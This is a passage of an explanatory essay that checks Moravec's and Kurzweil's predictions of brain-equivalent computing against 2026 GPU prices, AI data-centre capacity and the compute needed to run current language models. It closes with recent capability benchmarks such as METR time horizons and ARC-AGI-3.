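That figure is a theoretical maximum for 32-bit numbers. The card can do about twice as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers and four times as many, or 1.8 × 10^14, with 8-bit numbers. A cheaper AMD card, priced at $619 in Tom's Hardware's *This $619 PowerColor Radeon RX 9070 GRE is the cheapest around*, offers somewhat more for the money, with about 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits. So $1,000 buys roughly 4 to 5.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits.

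This is about half of Moravec's 10^14, though the figure at 8 bits exceeds it. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in converting his instructions into FLOP/s. He was also writing in 1998, when $1,000 bought about what $2,000 buys today, enough for the Nvidia card with $800 left for the rest of the computer. His forecast has therefore more or less come true on speed.

Moravec's prediction has failed on memory. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. This matched the usual ratio of memory to speed in computers, so he expected them to reach the required memory and speed at the same time. The RTX 5070 Ti has 16 gigabytes of memory, about 1/6,000 of his estimate.

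Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020. Six years later, the Nvidia card is still about 450 times too slow at 32 bits. Even with 4-bit numbers, which are probably too coarse for most purposes, it would be nearly 30 times too slow.

His mistake was mostly about how quickly prices would fall. Moravec mentioned that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintoshes into a machine that did 10^13 operations per second for about $6 million. The same speed now costs about $270 at the Nvidia card's price, a 22,000-fold fall in 22 years, or a halving about every 18 months. This overstates the fall, because the Virginia Tech figure is a measured 64-bit speed for a complete computer. In the late 1990s computers seemed to be doubling in performance every year, and Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate. Halving every year would have cut the price by a factor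 of four million.

Kurzweil's price forecast looks better if one also corrects his figure for the brain, because the two errors happen to offset each other. With one signal per second at each synapse instead of 200, his estimate falls to 10^14, and a $1,000 machine matches it in the 2020s after all.

Prices have recently risen. Nvidia launched the faster RTX 5080 at $999 in January 2025, but by late October 2026 the cheapest one from a reputable seller cost $1,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen 35 per cent in three months. The main reason is a shortage of memory chips, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). Manufacturers have been diverting memory to AI data centres, so people who want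 the brain's estimated computing power at home now have to compete with AI companies for it.

Those companies are also the best evidence against Moravec's view that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a count by Epoch AI, which found that the largest known AI data centres have the power of 15.8 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia processor that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so one chip matches Carlsmith's central estimate, and together they come to

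15.8 million × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

The 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list together perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic. Even if lower-precision arithmetic made them all six times faster, as it did Frontier, the data centres would have more than a hundred times as much computing power.

Moravec had noticed the reason for spending this much. In the same 1998 paper, he pointed out that an animal has to learn for itself, but a trained program can be copied, so each customer's copy is "born" fully educated. He imagined factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power doing the training. A company that can sell millions of copies of a trained program can afford to spend a lot on training it, but Moravec didn't apply this to his argument about the $20 million machine.

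### What current AI uses to run

The data centres serve many users at once, so their size doesn't show how much computing one copy of a system needs. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models, but one can work out the figure for an open model. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters. (The model contains more than that, but uses only some of its parts for any one token.) Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token needs

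2 × 49 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP,

and at 100 tokens a second the model runs on about 10^13 FLOP/s. That is a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain and a hundredth of Carlsmith's.

The computing power needed depends heavily on the assumed speed. People speak at three or four tokens a second. Llama 3.1, the model from the 2025 imitation games, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, yet it could produce text at that speed on about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. But many newer systems write out long reasoning before they answer. If Mistral Large 4 had to write 5,000 tokens of reasoning for a question that a person answers in five seconds, it would need 1,000 tokens a second, or 10^14 FLOP/s, to answer as quickly.

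The sum also leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares the current token with all the earlier ones. With short texts this adds little. For a model of GPT-3's shape, with 96 layers that each handle 12,288 numbers per token, looking back over 100,000 tokens would take about

4 × 96 × 12,288 × 100,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10^11 FLOP,

which is more than the 3.5 × 10^11 for its parameters. Newer designs use various tricks to reduce this.

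Memory bandwidth is again a tighter limit than arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, the processor must fetch 49 gigabytes for every token, or 4.9 terabytes a second at 100 tokens a second. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 terabytes a second. A single conversation at this speed therefore needs more than one H100, although it uses only 1 per cent of one chip's arithmetic capacity. Companies avoid most of this waste by processing many conversations together, so that each parameter they fetch is used for all of them.

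Mistral Large 4 can converse, write programs and answer questions on many subjects with fewer operations per second than most estimates for the brain. It isn't human-level, though, so this doesn't show that 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for human-level AI. Kurzweil's forecasts about conversation have held up better than his forecasts about price. In his 1999 book he expected machines to pass the Turing test routinely by 2029, though he thought people would still be arguing about how machine intelligence compares with human intelligence.

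### How near present systems are

METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which dates from 2023. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The tasks are mostly in software, where a typical person would make almost no progress in 16 hours, so on this kind of work the best systems are already well past human level as defined here. But they fail at half their attempts at the longest tasks, a failure rate that few employers would accept from a programmer.

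ARC-AGI-3 is nearly the opposite kind of test. It is a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When it appeared in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

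The lower figure is fairer for comparing models, since every model gets the same harness. The model was the same in both cases, so some of what looked like a missing ability was a problem with the ordinary software around it. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at or above human level.

Open-ended work seems to be harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Most people couldn't do this research either, so the experiment is better evidence of how far AI is from replacing scientists than of how far it is from human level in the ordinary sense.

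Experts disagree about how much is left to do. In September, Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is artificial general intelligence, according to the newspaper *Expansión*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. That is a much higher bar than matching a typical person. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
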